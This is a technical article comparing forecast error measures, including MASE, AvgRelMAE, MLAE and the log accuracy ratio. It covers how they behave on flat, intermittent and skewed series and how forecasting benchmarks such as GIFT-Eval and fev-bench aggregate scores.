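Taking the geometric mean of ordinary MASE values also removes Q from comparisons between methods, because log(MAE/Q) = log(MAE) − log(Q) and the average of log(Q) is the same for every method. In the collection of 99 ordinary series and one flat one, the geometric means are 0.63 for method B and 0.83 for method A. Method B, which is better on 99 of the series, now ranks first, with errors 24% lower on average. If Q on the flat series were a million times smaller, both means would rise by 15%, and method B's would still be 24% lower.

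The geometric mean can also hide a severe failure on a single series. If a method halves the benchmark's error on nine series and multiplies it by 100 on a tenth, the geometric mean of its error ratios is 0.85, which suggests a 15% improvement. The arithmetic mean is 10.45. A firm that loses money in proportion to its scaled errors should prefer the arithmetic mean, because its extra loss on the tenth series outweighs its savings on the other nine. The geometric mean is better for measuring the factor by which a method typically changes the error. However, it treats a cut from 0.02 to 0.01 as equal to a cut from 2 to 1, which overstates the smaller cut if nobody notices errors as small as 0.02.

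### What managers' adjustments were worth

Davydenko and Fildes applied these measures to their 412 products. The data cover March 2004 to July 2007 and contain 6,882 monthly forecasts, each made one month ahead by a computer. Managers changed 4,779 of them, raising 3,394, typically by about half, and lowering 1,385, typically by about a quarter. The computer's forecasts are the benchmark for AvgRelMAE, so their own AvgRelMAE is 1.

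| | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, before and after | 38.9%, 61.5% | 70.5%, 45.1% | 47.9%, 56.9% |
| MASE, before and after | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.96, 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE, after | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Share of adjustments that reduced the error | 53.5% | 66.1% | 57.1% |

The measures all show that lowering a forecast usually helped. For raised forecasts, MAPE shows serious harm, MASE shows no change and AvgRelMAE shows a 4% improvement. Over all adjustments, AvgRelMAE shows a 10% improvement and MASE shows one of about 6%.

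A gain of 4% is small, but slightly more than half of the upward adjustments reduced the error (95% confidence interval 51.8% to 55.2%), which supports it. This proportion ignores the size of the errors, so it cannot confirm the 4% figure, but it does not depend on Q or on the choice of mean.

MASE probably failed to show the gain partly because of outliers. The products had histories of very different lengths, and some of the short ones produced extremely large scaled errors. Evaluators often trim outliers by dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. Davydenko and Fildes warn that this biases the result when the distribution is lopsided, as it is for scaled errors, because the values dropped at the top are much further from the centre than those dropped at the bottom. Trimming 5% reversed the conclusion for the MAD/Mean ratio, which rose from 0.36 to 0.37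 after adjustment with all the data but fell from 0.33 to 0.31 with the trimmed data.

The logarithms of the relative MAEs had a much more symmetrical distribution. Trimming 5% of them changed the overall AvgRelMAE only from 0.90 to 0.89.

### Zero errors and short test periods

AvgRelMAE requires every MAE to be above zero, because the logarithm of a zero ratio is minus infinity. GMRAE, the geometric mean of single relative errors, can be zero or infinite if just one forecast is exactly right. AvgRelMAE can be too, but only if a method's forecasts are exactly right for a whole test period.

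Davydenko and Fildes mention this as the only restriction and recommend AvgRelMAE for intermittent series. The restriction matters most for those series. A part that sells in 10% of months has a 28% chance of selling nothing in a 12-month test period, the same as in a 12-month training period. If it sells nothing in the test period, a forecast of zero has an MAE of zero. In a warehouse with thousands of such parts, an all-zero forecast would almost certainly get a perfect AvgRelMAE.

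AvgRelMAE is biased when test periods are very short. With one error per series, it equals GMRAE, which overrates a method that is often nearly right and occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes showed this by simulating a million pairs of errors. One method's errors followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many small errors and a few very large ones. The other's followed a normal distribution with the same variance. The GMRAE was about 0.69, although the two methods have the same root mean squared error and the ratio of their expected absolute errors is 0.80.

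The bias shrinks as each series contributes more errors, because averaging within a series comes before the logarithm. For a more extreme case, suppose the benchmark always misses by 1 unit, while the method misses by 0.1 or 1.9 units with equal probability. Both have an expected absolute error of 1, so a fair comparison over many series should give a ratio of 1.

| Errors per series | AvgRelMAE over many series |
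|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.96 |

In their experiments, Davydenko and Fildes found the bias negligible with more than four errors per series. That is reasonable if two methods make similar kinds of errors, but when the errors differ as much as they do here, the bias is still 11% with five per series.

### Adding a constant before the logarithm

The shifted geometric mean deals with zeros by adding a small constant ε to every score s before taking the logarithm:

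shifted geometric mean = exp( mean of log(s + ε) ) − ε

Subtracting ε at the end makes the average of identical scores equal to that score. Published versions differ on this step. *xRFM* (2025), which presents a method for learning from tabular data, uses an ε of 0.01 and does not subtract it. *This Time is Different* uses 10⁻⁵ for BOOM and prints a formula that adds it again at the end, which makes no practical difference with a constant that small.

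The size of ε determines how much a perfect score of 0 lowers the geometric mean. A model that scores 0.7 on all 100 tasks has a mean of 0.7. If it scores 0.7 on 99 tasks and 0 on the other, the mean is lower, and the smaller ε is, the larger the drop.

| ε | Average with one perfect score | Number of tasks on which halving the score has the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no number is enough |
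| 10⁻⁸ | 0.584 | 26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.626 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.670 | 6 |

With BOOM's constant ε, getting one flat series exactly right lowers the average as much as halving the error on 16 others. The constant has almost no effect on scores well above it. A fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ keeps 96% of the effect it would have in an ordinary geometric mean, while a fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ keeps 4%.

Over the 6,750 tasks in BOOM's public ranking, one perfect score lowers the average by only about 0.17%. Ten would lower it by 1.6%, almost as much as the smallest improvement that *A Verifier from the Past* reports on BOOM (1.7%). Small differences between models may therefore depend partly on which of them predicts constant series exactly. A larger ε, such as 0.01, would reduce the influence of perfect scores but also hide some real differences between very accurate forecasts.

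These scores are ratios, so they remain independent of the data's units after ε is added. If the same constant were added to a raw MAE, its effect would depend on the units.

### How GIFT-Eval and fev-bench combine scores

The two main benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models take the arithmetic mean across series within a task and the geometric mean across tasks.

The GIFT-Eval benchmark has about 144,000 series from 23 datasets, divided into 97 configurations that each combine a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast length. When Aksu, Woo and colleagues introduced it in *GIFT-EVAL* (2024), they scored point forecasts with MAPE, but the benchmark now uses MASE. Under the project's submission guide, Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*, submitters average over all series, forecast windows and time steps in a configuration at once. The benchmark then divides this average by the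 seasonal naive forecast's average for that configuration. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) and other recent papers describe the final score as the geometric mean of the 97 ratios.

*t₀* (2026), a report on a new forecasting model, lists scores for models that forecast without being trained on the benchmark's data. TimesFM-3.0 leads with 0.667, followed by Granite-PatchTST-FM with 0.685. Here a value below 1 does mean that the model beat the seasonal naive forecast, on average, on the test data. The names can cause confusion. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines this ratio and then calls it MASE throughout.

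Every configuration has the same weight, whatever its size. The 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition form one configuration, while 22 series with a reading every ten seconds appear in at least three. *Pythia* (2026) follows the same steps for the MUSE benchmark, with 29 groups, and notes that the result differs from an average over individual forecast windows.

In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues also take the arithmetic mean of the scaled errors within each of 100 tasks and divide by the seasonal naive forecast's result. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, take the geometric mean and subtract it from 1. The result is the skill score. A skill score of 48.7%, which *t₀* gives for TimesFM-3.0, means that the model's loss is 51.3% of the seasonal naive forecast's. (This figure uses the scaled quantile loss, which has the same denominator as MASE but scores nine points of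 the predicted distribution.)

Shchur and colleagues chose the geometric mean because ratios such as 1/2 and 2 cancel, and because the ranking of models then doesn't depend on the baseline. Replacing the seasonal naive forecast with another baseline would multiply every model's geometric mean by the same number, but only if all the ratios stay between the two limits. Because of the lower limit, a perfect forecast counts as a ratio of 0.01 instead of 0.

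fev-bench sometimes replaces a model's score on a task with another model's. If a model fails on a task, it receives the seasonal naive forecast's score. If its developers say they trained it on the task's dataset, it receives the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model. The second rule applied to eight tasks for the first version of *t₀* and lowered its skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%.

### Dividing before or after averaging

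On a single series, dividing a model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE cancels Q. But GIFT-Eval and fev-bench average over series before they divide, and then Q does not cancel. Write Nᵢ for the seasonal naive forecast's test MAE on series i. If all the series have the same number of test errors, the ratio of the averages is

Σ (MAEᵢ / Qᵢ) / Σ (Nᵢ / Qᵢ) = Σ wᵢ × (MAEᵢ / Nᵢ), where wᵢ = (Nᵢ / Qᵢ) / Σ (Nⱼ / Qⱼ)

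This is an arithmetic mean of the relative MAEs, with each series weighted by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE, so the weights still depend on Q. A series that was flat in training but moved in the test period gets a very large weight.

If the seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 1 on each of 99 ordinary series and 50 on one flat series, the flat series contributes about a third of the arithmetic mean.

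| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative MAE, each ordinary series | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Relative MAE, flat series | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average first, then divide | 0.699 | 0.734 |
| Divide first, then geometric mean | 0.796 | 0.603 |

Averaging first still ranks the wrong method ahead, but the geometric mean over configurations limits the effect on the overall score. If this were one of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations, method B's 5% disadvantage would raise B's overall score by only 0.05%.

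If an extreme series like the Danish hydroelectric one raised a model's ratio a millionfold in one configuration, the model's overall score would rise by 15%. That would move TimesFM-3.0 from first to sixteenth among the 18 models that *t₀* lists. The limits in fev-bench protect better against this, because a ratio of 100 on one of 100 tasks raises the geometric mean by only 4.7% compared with a ratio of 1.

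Dividing on each series first removes Q, but a flat test period then causes trouble instead of a flat training period. In the lubricant data, Q is 2.52 because sales varied a good deal in the first two years. If the firm had sold nothing in the third year, the naive forecast of zero would have had no error. Forecasting the training mean of 1.33 would have had an unremarkable MASE of 0.53 but an infinite relative MAE.

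If exactly one container had sold that year, the relative MAE would be 15. In a geometric mean over 100 series, a ratio of 15 raises the result by less than 3% compared with a ratio of 1, but an infinite ratio makes the average infinite. Averaging the errors over series before taking the ratio avoids this as long as the naive forecast makes an error on at least one series.

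## The logarithm of the absolute error

A geometric mean of error ratios still needs a denominator that isn't zero. The mean logarithm of absolute error (MLAE) has no denominator. It takes the logarithm of each error directly, after adding 1:

MLAE = mean of log(1 + |y − f|)

Without the 1, a single perfect forecast would score minus infinity. With it, a perfect forecast scores 0.

Burba and Chen scored their forecasts with MLAE as well as MASE. They argue that a large error usually has worse consequences than a small one, whatever series it comes from, and that scale-free measures don't reflect this. MAE does reflect the size of errors, but errors on small series hardly affect it if the collection also has much larger series. MLAE depends on scale less strongly than MAE does. A flat training period can distort MASE but not MLAE, because the formula for MLAE contains no training data.

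### Small errors and large errors

| Error | log(1 + error) | Fall in the score if the error is 10% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.11 |

When the absolute errors e are well below 1, log(1 + e) is almost equal to e, so MLAE is practically the same as MAE. When they are well above 1, adding 1 makes little difference, and MLAE behaves like the logarithm of the geometric mean of the errors. Every tenfold increase in e then adds about 2.3, the logarithm of 10, to log(1 + e).

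The last column matters most for comparing methods, because a comparison depends on differences between scores. For errors above about 10, a 10% improvement changes the score by about 0.1. For errors below 0.1, it changes the score by roughly a tenth of the error, so series with tiny errors have almost no influence on the comparison.

MLAE works well on two collections where other measures failed. For the wholesaler, method A has an MAE of 1 for garden gates and 500 for light bulbs, and method B has an MAE of 5 for gates and 490 for bulbs. B has a slightly lower average MAE despite its poor forecasts for gates. If every error in a series is as large as the series' MAE, A has the lower average MLAE, 3.46 compared with 3.99, and its average is still lower if the wholesaler counts bulbs in thousands.

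The other collection has 99 ordinary series and one flat one. Suppose method A has an error of 8 on each ordinary series and 0.5 on the flat one, while method B has errors of 6 and 1. The average MLAE is 2.18 for A and 1.93 for B, so B, which is better on 99 of the 100 series, ranks first. MLAE can also rank forecasts for a constant series. If the series stays at 50, forecasts of 50, 50.1 and 5,000 score 0, 0.095 and 8.5.

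### A change of units can reverse the ranking

Suppose two forecasters each forecast the same two products, and the firm adds up the logarithms.

| | Errors, in units | Total, in units | Total, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster E | 1 and 1,000 | 7.60 | 0.69 |
| Forecaster F | 3 and 600 | 7.78 | 0.47 |

E ranks first if the firm counts in units and F ranks first if it counts in thousands, although the forecasts are the same. In the example of gates and bulbs, the ranking by MAE reversed when the wholesaler changed the unit for bulbs alone. Here both products change units together, and MAE would rank F first in either unit.

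Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them, so in units E scores 2 × 1,001 = 2,002 and F scores 4 × 601 = 2,404. E's twofold advantage on the small product outweighs F's advantage on the large one. In thousands, the errors on the small product are 0.001 and 0.003, and adding 1 to each makes them almost identical. The ranking reverses once the unit is larger than about two items, so F ranks first even when items are counted in dozens.

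A score is homogeneous if multiplying the forecast and the actual value by any positive number c multiplies the score by a fixed power of c. The power is 1 for absolute errors and 2 for squared errors. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016), which is about checking banks' risk forecasts, points out that changing the currency can't alter the forecasts' ranking under such a score. MLAE isn't homogeneous, because the 1 in its formula isn't multiplied by c.

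Economists have run into the same problem when studying how a policy affects earnings. Some people earn nothing, so economists often use log(1 + earnings) or a similar function and read the result as a percentage effect. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that if the policy changes the share of people with zero earnings, changing the units can make the estimated effect any size. They recalculated results from recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar function. In half of these papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a conversion from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%.

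Their proof also applies to MLAE, with absolute errors in place of earnings and a switch from one forecasting method to another in place of the policy. The difficulty arises when two methods differ in how often their forecasts are exactly right, giving an error of zero. Suppose one method is exactly right half the time and off by 20 units otherwise, while another is always off by 5. The first method's MLAE is lower by 0.27 when errors are measured in single units and by 2.4 in hundredths of a unit, but it is higher in hundreds of units. The choice of units matters especially for intermittent series, where exact forecasts are common.

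One remedy is the score log(1 + |y − f| / c), where c is an amount in the same units as the data, such as 10 boxes or $500, so that any change of units cancels. The score is nearly linear for errors well below c and nearly logarithmic for errors well above it, so an evaluator could set c to the smallest error that matters in practice. Plain MLAE sets c to 1 in whatever unit the data use.

Burba and Chen had already divided each dataset by its average level, so in effect they set c to that level. Adding a very large series to the dataset raises the average, which can change how methods rank on the other series.

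### Which forecasts MLAE rewards

Errors of 0 and 8 have the same MAE as errors of 4 and 4, but their MLAE is 1.10 rather than 1.61, because the first four units of an error add more to the score than the next four. Like GMRAE, MLAE therefore favours methods that are often exactly right and occasionally far off.

Taking the logarithm of the absolute error changes the best forecast to submit. Suppose a product sells nothing with probability 0.4 and sells 10, 20 or 30 units with probability 0.2 each. The median is 10 and the mean is 12.

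| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected MLAE, in units | Expected MLAE, in hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.78 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.05 | 0.094 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 2.27 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.18 | 0.111 |

The expected MLAE is concave between two neighbouring outcomes and has no minimum between them, so the best forecast is always one of the possible outcomes. The mean scores worse than either 10 or 20 because it is never exactly right. In units, the best forecast is 0, even though the product sells something 60% of the time. Under MASE, zero is the best forecast only if the product sells nothing at least half the time, so MLAE makes the problem with intermittent series worse.

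The best forecast also depends on the units. To choose between 0 and 10, we compare log(1 + 30/u) with 2 log(1 + 10/u), where u is the number of items in a unit. The two are equal when u is 10. The best forecast is 0 if the firm counts in units of fewer than 10 items, and 10 if it counts in larger units, such as dozens or hundreds.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives a general condition for a penalty to reward forecasting the median. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty must have the form |g(f) − g(y)|, where g is a function that never decreases. The penalty for forecasting 20 when the outcome is 0 then equals the penalty for forecasting 10 when the outcome is 0 plus the penalty for forecasting 20 when the outcome is 10. MLAE doesn't satisfy this condition, because its penalty is 3.04 for the single error of 20 but totals 4.80 for the two errors of 10.

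Gneiting argues that evaluators should either tell forecasters the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median. In one of his simulations, a forecaster who knew how a volatile asset price was generated predicted its mean every day and had an MAE of 0.97. Another always predicted 0.05 and had an MAE of 0.96. The first forecaster did worse because predicting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and nobody had told her which measure would be used. With MLAE, forecasters would also have to know the units.

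The difference disappears when the possible outcomes are symmetric around a single peak. The centre is then both the mean and the median, and it has the lowest expected MLAE in any unit. So MLAE is a poor guide mainly for skewed series and series with many zeros.

### Whether a measure should be scale-free

Burba and Chen's objection to scale-free measures is reasonable. A retailer loses more from a 10% error on its best-selling product than from a 10% error on one that hardly sells, but MASE can treat the two errors as equal. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and machine-learning practitioners, recommends that anyone who knows what errors cost should rank models by that cost. The owner in its example, who trades electricity on short-term contracts and pays a known price for supplying too much or too little, doesn't need a scale-free score.

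But "scale-free" covers two properties. The first is that the ranking of methods stays the same when all series change units together, as when a firm reports everything in euros instead of dollars. The second is that the ranking stays the same when only one series changes units. The argument from cost counts only against the second, since a loss of $500 is the same loss when written as 50,000 cents.

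The forecasting library AutoGluon includes the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which is the MAD/Mean ratio taken over all series at once, with absolute actual values in the denominator. Multiplying every series and its forecasts by the same factor leaves WAPE unchanged, but series with larger values count for more.

| | MASE | MAE | WAPE | MLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking if all series change units together | yes | yes | yes | no |
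| Same ranking if one series changes units | yes | no | no | no |

MLAE has neither property, and it doesn't track costs very well either. If an error in stock grows from 100 to 1,000 units, the cost of the surplus probably grows about tenfold, but the score rises by only 50%. When errors are well above 1, a 10% improvement lowers the score by practically the same amount on a large series as on a small one, so the extra cost of large errors has almost no influence on which method ranks first. That cost has a strong influence only when errors are well below 1, where MLAE is nearly the same as MAE and therefore gives small series little weight.

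A firm that knows roughly what its errors cost can convert them to money and use MAE. If it wants small series to count for more than their cost warrants, it can choose the weights openly, as the M5 organizers did when they weighted scaled errors by dollar sales. A scale-free measure is better for researchers who want to know which method forecasts better in general, because they have little reason to give a series more weight when its numbers are larger.

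### Burba and Chen's experiment

Burba and Chen compared MASE and MLAE on four hierarchical datasets, in which detailed series add up to totals. The smallest has 6 weekly series of US dairy sales. The others have 13 daily series of a Walmart product's sales, 89 quarterly series of Australian tourism, and 772 series of electricity use in New York State, with 36 months for training and 12 for testing. They forecast each series one step ahead, then used six methods to make the forecasts add up.

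The simplest method is bottom-up, which forecasts only the most detailed series and sums them. Two top-down methods forecast the total and split it, one by past shares and the other by forecast shares. Optimal combination and trace minimization forecast every series and mix the results with fixed linear formulas. The sixth is the neural network Burba and Chen proposed. They trained one version to minimize MASE and another to minimize MLAE, and scored each on the measure it was trained for.

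On the electricity data, the two measures give very different impressions of optimal combination.

| Method | MASE | MLAE |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.704 | 0.0567 |
| Bottom-up | 0.704 | 0.0569 |
| Trace minimization | 0.704 | 0.0575 |
| Top-down, forecast shares | 0.722 | 0.0580 |
| Optimal combination | 3.078 | 0.0600 |
| Top-down, past shares | 0.963 | 0.0742 |

Optimal combination comes last by a wide margin on MASE, with a score more than four times that of bottom-up. It does better on MLAE, where it is 5% worse than bottom-up and clearly better than splitting the total by past shares. The pattern is milder in the tourism data, where optimal combination comes last on MASE and fourth on MLAE.

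The appendix gives the electricity results for each level of the hierarchy. It describes "Level 0" as the top, but the overall averages are correct only if "Level 0" has 416 series, so the labels must be reversed. The MASE values below use the corrected labels.

| Level | Number of series | Optimal combination | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| State total | 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Counties | 60 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
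| Types of customer | 295 | 2.33 | 0.69 |
| Providers | 416 | 3.95 | 0.72 |

The gap is widest among the most detailed series, where the MLAE of optimal combination is only 7% higher than that of bottom-up. The gap doesn't depend on the large number of detailed series either. *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020), a similar comparison on other data, weights every level equally. With equal weights here, optimal combination would still be at 1.87 and bottom-up at 0.63.

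Near-constant series could explain the gap, since a small error on such a series gives a huge MASE but a small MLAE. This is an inference from the scores, as Burba and Chen don't attribute the gap to near-constant series or report the values of Q.

Small series that vary normally could have the same effect. Statisticians often calculate optimal combination by ordinary least squares, which is practical for large hierarchies according to *Reconciling forecasts of infant mortality rates at national and sub-national levels* (2016). *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that, with this method, the final forecasts for a total and each of its two series are two thirds their own forecast and one third the forecast implied by the other two. These weights don't depend on the sizes of the series.

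Suppose the forecasts are 10,000 for one customer group, 10 for another and 10,310 for the total. The total is 300 higher than the sum of its parts. Least squares removes the difference by adding 100 to each part and subtracting 100 from the total, so the forecast for the small group rises from 10 to 110. If the group's actual use is 10 and Q is 2, the MASE is 50, even though a series that typically changes by a fifth of its level each month is far from constant. If Burba and Chen used this form of optimal combination, small series alone could have produced much of the gap.

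In that case, the high MASE would point to a real defect, because forecasting 110 for a customer group that uses 10 is a serious mistake for anyone planning at that level. MLAE makes the defect look minor because an error of 100 units is small compared with the average series. Which measure is more useful on these data depends on whether anyone needs the detailed forecasts.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the logarithm itself. Burba and Chen's scaling made an error of 1 as large as the average value in the dataset. Any error above 1 scores at least log 2, or 0.69, so bottom-up's average score of 0.0569 on the electricity data means that at most 8% of its errors were that large. Most errors were small enough that MLAE is nearly the same as MAE.

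The exceptions are near the top of the hierarchy. Each of the four levels adds up to the same total, so the state total is 772/4 = 193 times the overall average. A 5% error in forecasting it is almost 10 times that average, which the logarithm reduces to 2.4. Large series still count for more in the MLAE. The state total and the 60 counties make up 8% of the series and about 7% of bottom-up's MASE, but about 30% of its MLAE.

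The neural network had the best score on both measures for three of the four datasets, but its lead on the electricity data was only 0.04% by MASE and about 0.4% by MLAE. Both differences were statistically significant, which is easier to achieve with more than 9,000 test errors. On the tourism data, it beat the next best method by 6% on MASE and 4% on MLAE. Burba and Chen present the freedom to train on any measure as a main advantage of their network. They didn't score the MASE-trained version by MLAE or the MLAE-trained version by MASE, so we can't tell from their results whether matching the training loss to the measure helped.

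### Logarithms in training losses

Datadog used a logarithm of the error to train the first version of Toto, its model for monitoring data. Toto predicts a mixture of 24 bell-shaped distributions for each future value, and its training loss rewards mixtures that give a high probability to what happened. Training of this kind can go wrong if one of the distributions shrinks onto a single data point. To prevent this and to limit the influence of outliers, *This Time is Different* adds a second part, the Cauchy loss, which depends only on the error e of the mixture's mean:

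Cauchy loss = log(1 + ½ (e/δ)²), with δ = 0.1

The loss log(1 + e²/2), where e is the error, comes from a family of losses that Barron (2017) introduced for computer vision in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*. One parameter of the family controls how much large errors count. Barron (2025), in *A Power Transform*, derives the loss by applying the function log(1 + x) to half the squared error. MLAE applies the same function to the absolute error.

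| Error | log(1 + error) | Cauchy loss | ½ (e/δ)² without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 13.1 | 500,000 |

A single miss of 100 counts as much as 10,000 misses of 1 under squared error, but only as much as about three under the Cauchy loss. *On the Robustness of Kernel Ridge Regression Using the Cauchy Loss Function* (2025) points out that the expected absolute error can be infinite if outliers are extreme enough, while the expected Cauchy loss remains finite. MLAE has the same advantage over MAE because it also grows only logarithmically.

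MLAE and the Cauchy loss differ for small errors. MLAE rises most steeply at zero, so it especially rewards exact forecasts. The Cauchy loss is flat at zero and behaves like a squared error up to about 0.14 when δ is 0.1. In that range, two equal errors give a lower loss than one perfect forecast and one error twice as large. For large errors they give a higher loss, as they do under MLAE.

Toto's loss also avoids most of MLAE's problem with units. According to Stepka and colleagues, who inspected the released code, Toto calculates its loss in standardized units, so δ is a tenth of a series' own standard deviation and not a tenth of a request or a byte. (The 0.1 added to the variance keeps this from being exactly scale-free.)

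Datadog's researchers chose the loss with an automated search for the model settings that gave the lowest MAE on held-out monitoring data. The selected settings gave the Cauchy loss a weight of 43% and the probability part 57%. The researchers let δ range from 0.1 to 3, and the selected value was 0.101, so close to the lower limit that a smaller one might have worked better. They also trained Toto with and without the Cauchy loss, and found that including it made the central forecasts significantly more accurate without harming the predicted distributions.

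The next version, *Toto 2.0*, dropped both parts. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report that the mixture became numerically unstable in larger models and that training diverged when predictions came close to zero. Toto 2.0 instead predicts nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and trains on the quantile loss, which for the median is half the absolute error. For each quantile, the gradient with respect to the prediction depends only on whether the prediction was too high or too low, so outliers have limited influence even without a logarithm.

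A logarithm still appears in Toto 2.0, but Khwaja and colleagues apply it to the values of the series. After standardizing each value to z, they replace it with

arcsinh(z) = log(z + √(z² + 1))

This function is close to z for values near zero and to log(2z) for large positive ones, and it also works for negative values. Because it always increases, the median of the transformed values is the transformed median, so the model still learns to predict the median. For two large positive values, the difference after the transformation is approximately the logarithm of their ratio, so forecasting 200 when the actual value is 100 gives about the same error as forecasting 2,000 when it is 1,000.

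## The logarithm of the forecast-to-actual ratio

MLAE takes the logarithm of the error. Evaluators can instead take the logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, and then subtract:

log f − log y = log(f / y)

Tofallis named f/y the accuracy ratio, so its logarithm is called the log accuracy ratio. It is zero for a perfect forecast, positive for one that is too high and negative for one that is too low.

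MLAE depends on the size of the error in units, while the log accuracy ratio depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. If the actual value is 1,000 and the forecast is 1,100, log(1 + error) is 4.62 and the log accuracy ratio is 0.095. If the actual value is 1 and the forecast is 1.1, both are 0.095.

### Scale, flat series and symmetry

The log accuracy ratio is scale-free because multiplying a series and its forecasts by the same positive number leaves f/y unchanged. It also needs no training data, so a flat history cannot distort it. If a series has always been 50 and stays there, forecasts of 50, 50.1 and 5,000 have log ratios of 0, 0.002 and 4.6. A forecast of 51 has a log ratio of 0.02, whereas an error of 1 on the near-constant series had a MASE of 50.

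A forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it have log ratios of 0.69 and −0.69.

| Forecast | Absolute percentage error | sMAPE | Absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 10% | 9.5% | 0.095 |
| Twice the actual value | 100% | 67% | 0.69 |
| Half the actual value | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 100 times the actual value | 9,900% | 196% | 4.6 |
| A hundredth of the actual value | 99% | 196% | 4.6 |

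Percentage error, sMAPE and the log ratio nearly agree on small errors, because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, but they differ on large ones. The percentage error of a forecast that is too low can't exceed 100%, and sMAPE levels off at 200% in both directions, but the log ratio can grow without limit in either direction.

Like percentage errors, the log ratio requires data with a true zero, and it doesn't reflect how hard a series is to forecast. To judge difficulty, an evaluator has to score the naive forecast too.

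### Tofallis's case against MAPE

MAPE favours forecasts that are too low, and Tofallis proposed the log accuracy ratio as a replacement without this bias. He tested it on simulated data in which a random factor multiplied each value, so that the scatter grew with the level. On these data the log ratio was far better than MAPE at choosing between models.

To see why, suppose sales equal a typical level times a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About two thirds of the values lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical level. Three methods give the following forecasts.

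| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 22% below the typical level | 38% | 0.45 |
| The typical level | 43% | 0.40 |
| 28% above the typical level | 61% | 0.45 |

MAPE ranks the low forecast first, whereas the log ratio ranks the typical level first and scores the other two equally, because both are off by a factor of 1.28.

A measure based on ratios works best when errors are multiplicative. If errors are about the same size at every level, the log ratio overweights periods when the series is low. A forecast that is 5 units too high has a log ratio of 0.41 when the actual value is 10 and 0.005 when it is 1,000.

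Tofallis also proved that a model fitted by least squares on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean. For a single forecast f of several actual values y, the quantity to minimize is

Σ (log f − log y)²

The sum of squared log ratios is an ordinary sum of squares in the logarithms, so it is smallest when log f is the mean of log y, which makes f the geometric mean of the actual values. In a regression, the same argument applies to the values expected at each setting of the explanatory variables. Tofallis considers this an advantage over MAPE, whose best forecast is not a simple statistic.

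But the geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the values are equal. If a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 200 units in a month, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 125. A firm that ordered 100 units a month would buy 1,200 a year, while demand would be about 1,500. When values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50, the geometric mean is 27.5, which is closer to the ordinary mean of 30 than the forecast that minimizes MAPE, 22.4.

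Averaging the absolute log ratios instead of their squares rewards forecasting the median. The logarithm is an increasing function, so this average meets Gneiting's condition for rewarding the median, which MLAE fails. Under this measure, the best forecast between 10 and 50 is 30.

### Median symmetric accuracy

Few people can say offhand how bad a log ratio of 0.53 is. Morley, Brito and Welling, in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (2018), therefore convert it back to a percentage:

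median symmetric accuracy = 100 × (exp(median of |log(f / y)|) − 1)

Suppose the actual value is 100 five times and the forecasts are 110, 50, 130, 90 and 3,000. They are off by factors of 1.1, 2, 1.3, 1.11 and 30. The median factor is 1.3, so the median symmetric accuracy is 30%. Lower is better, despite the name. MAPE is 600%, almost entirely because of the last forecast. Using the mean of the absolute log ratios instead of the median would give 149%, so most of the resistance to outliers comes from the median rather than the logarithm.

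Morley and colleagues developed the median symmetric accuracy for forecasts of the number of electrons in the Earth's radiation belts, which varies by several orders of magnitude. Some earlier studies of these belts had calculated MAPE on the logarithms of the values. That method divides each error by the logarithm of the actual value, so the size of the values and their units affect the score again. For example, forecasts of 170,000 and 170 are both 70% too high when the actual values are 100,000 and 100. The median symmetric accuracy is 70%, while MAPE on the logarithms is 8.1%.

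One of their examples uses official US forecasts of the daily total of high-energy electrons reaching geosynchronous orbit, where many communications satellites fly. One forecast, from 29 August 2017, was far too high. MAPE was about 263,000% with that forecast and 276% without it. The median symmetric accuracy was 180% with it and 178% without it, so half of the forecasts were off by a factor of more than about 2.8.

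Morley and colleagues measure bias by taking the median of the signed log ratios and converting it in the same way. Without the outlier, this bias was −15%, so the typical forecast was somewhat too low. The mean percentage error was +210% because a few large overestimates dominated it.

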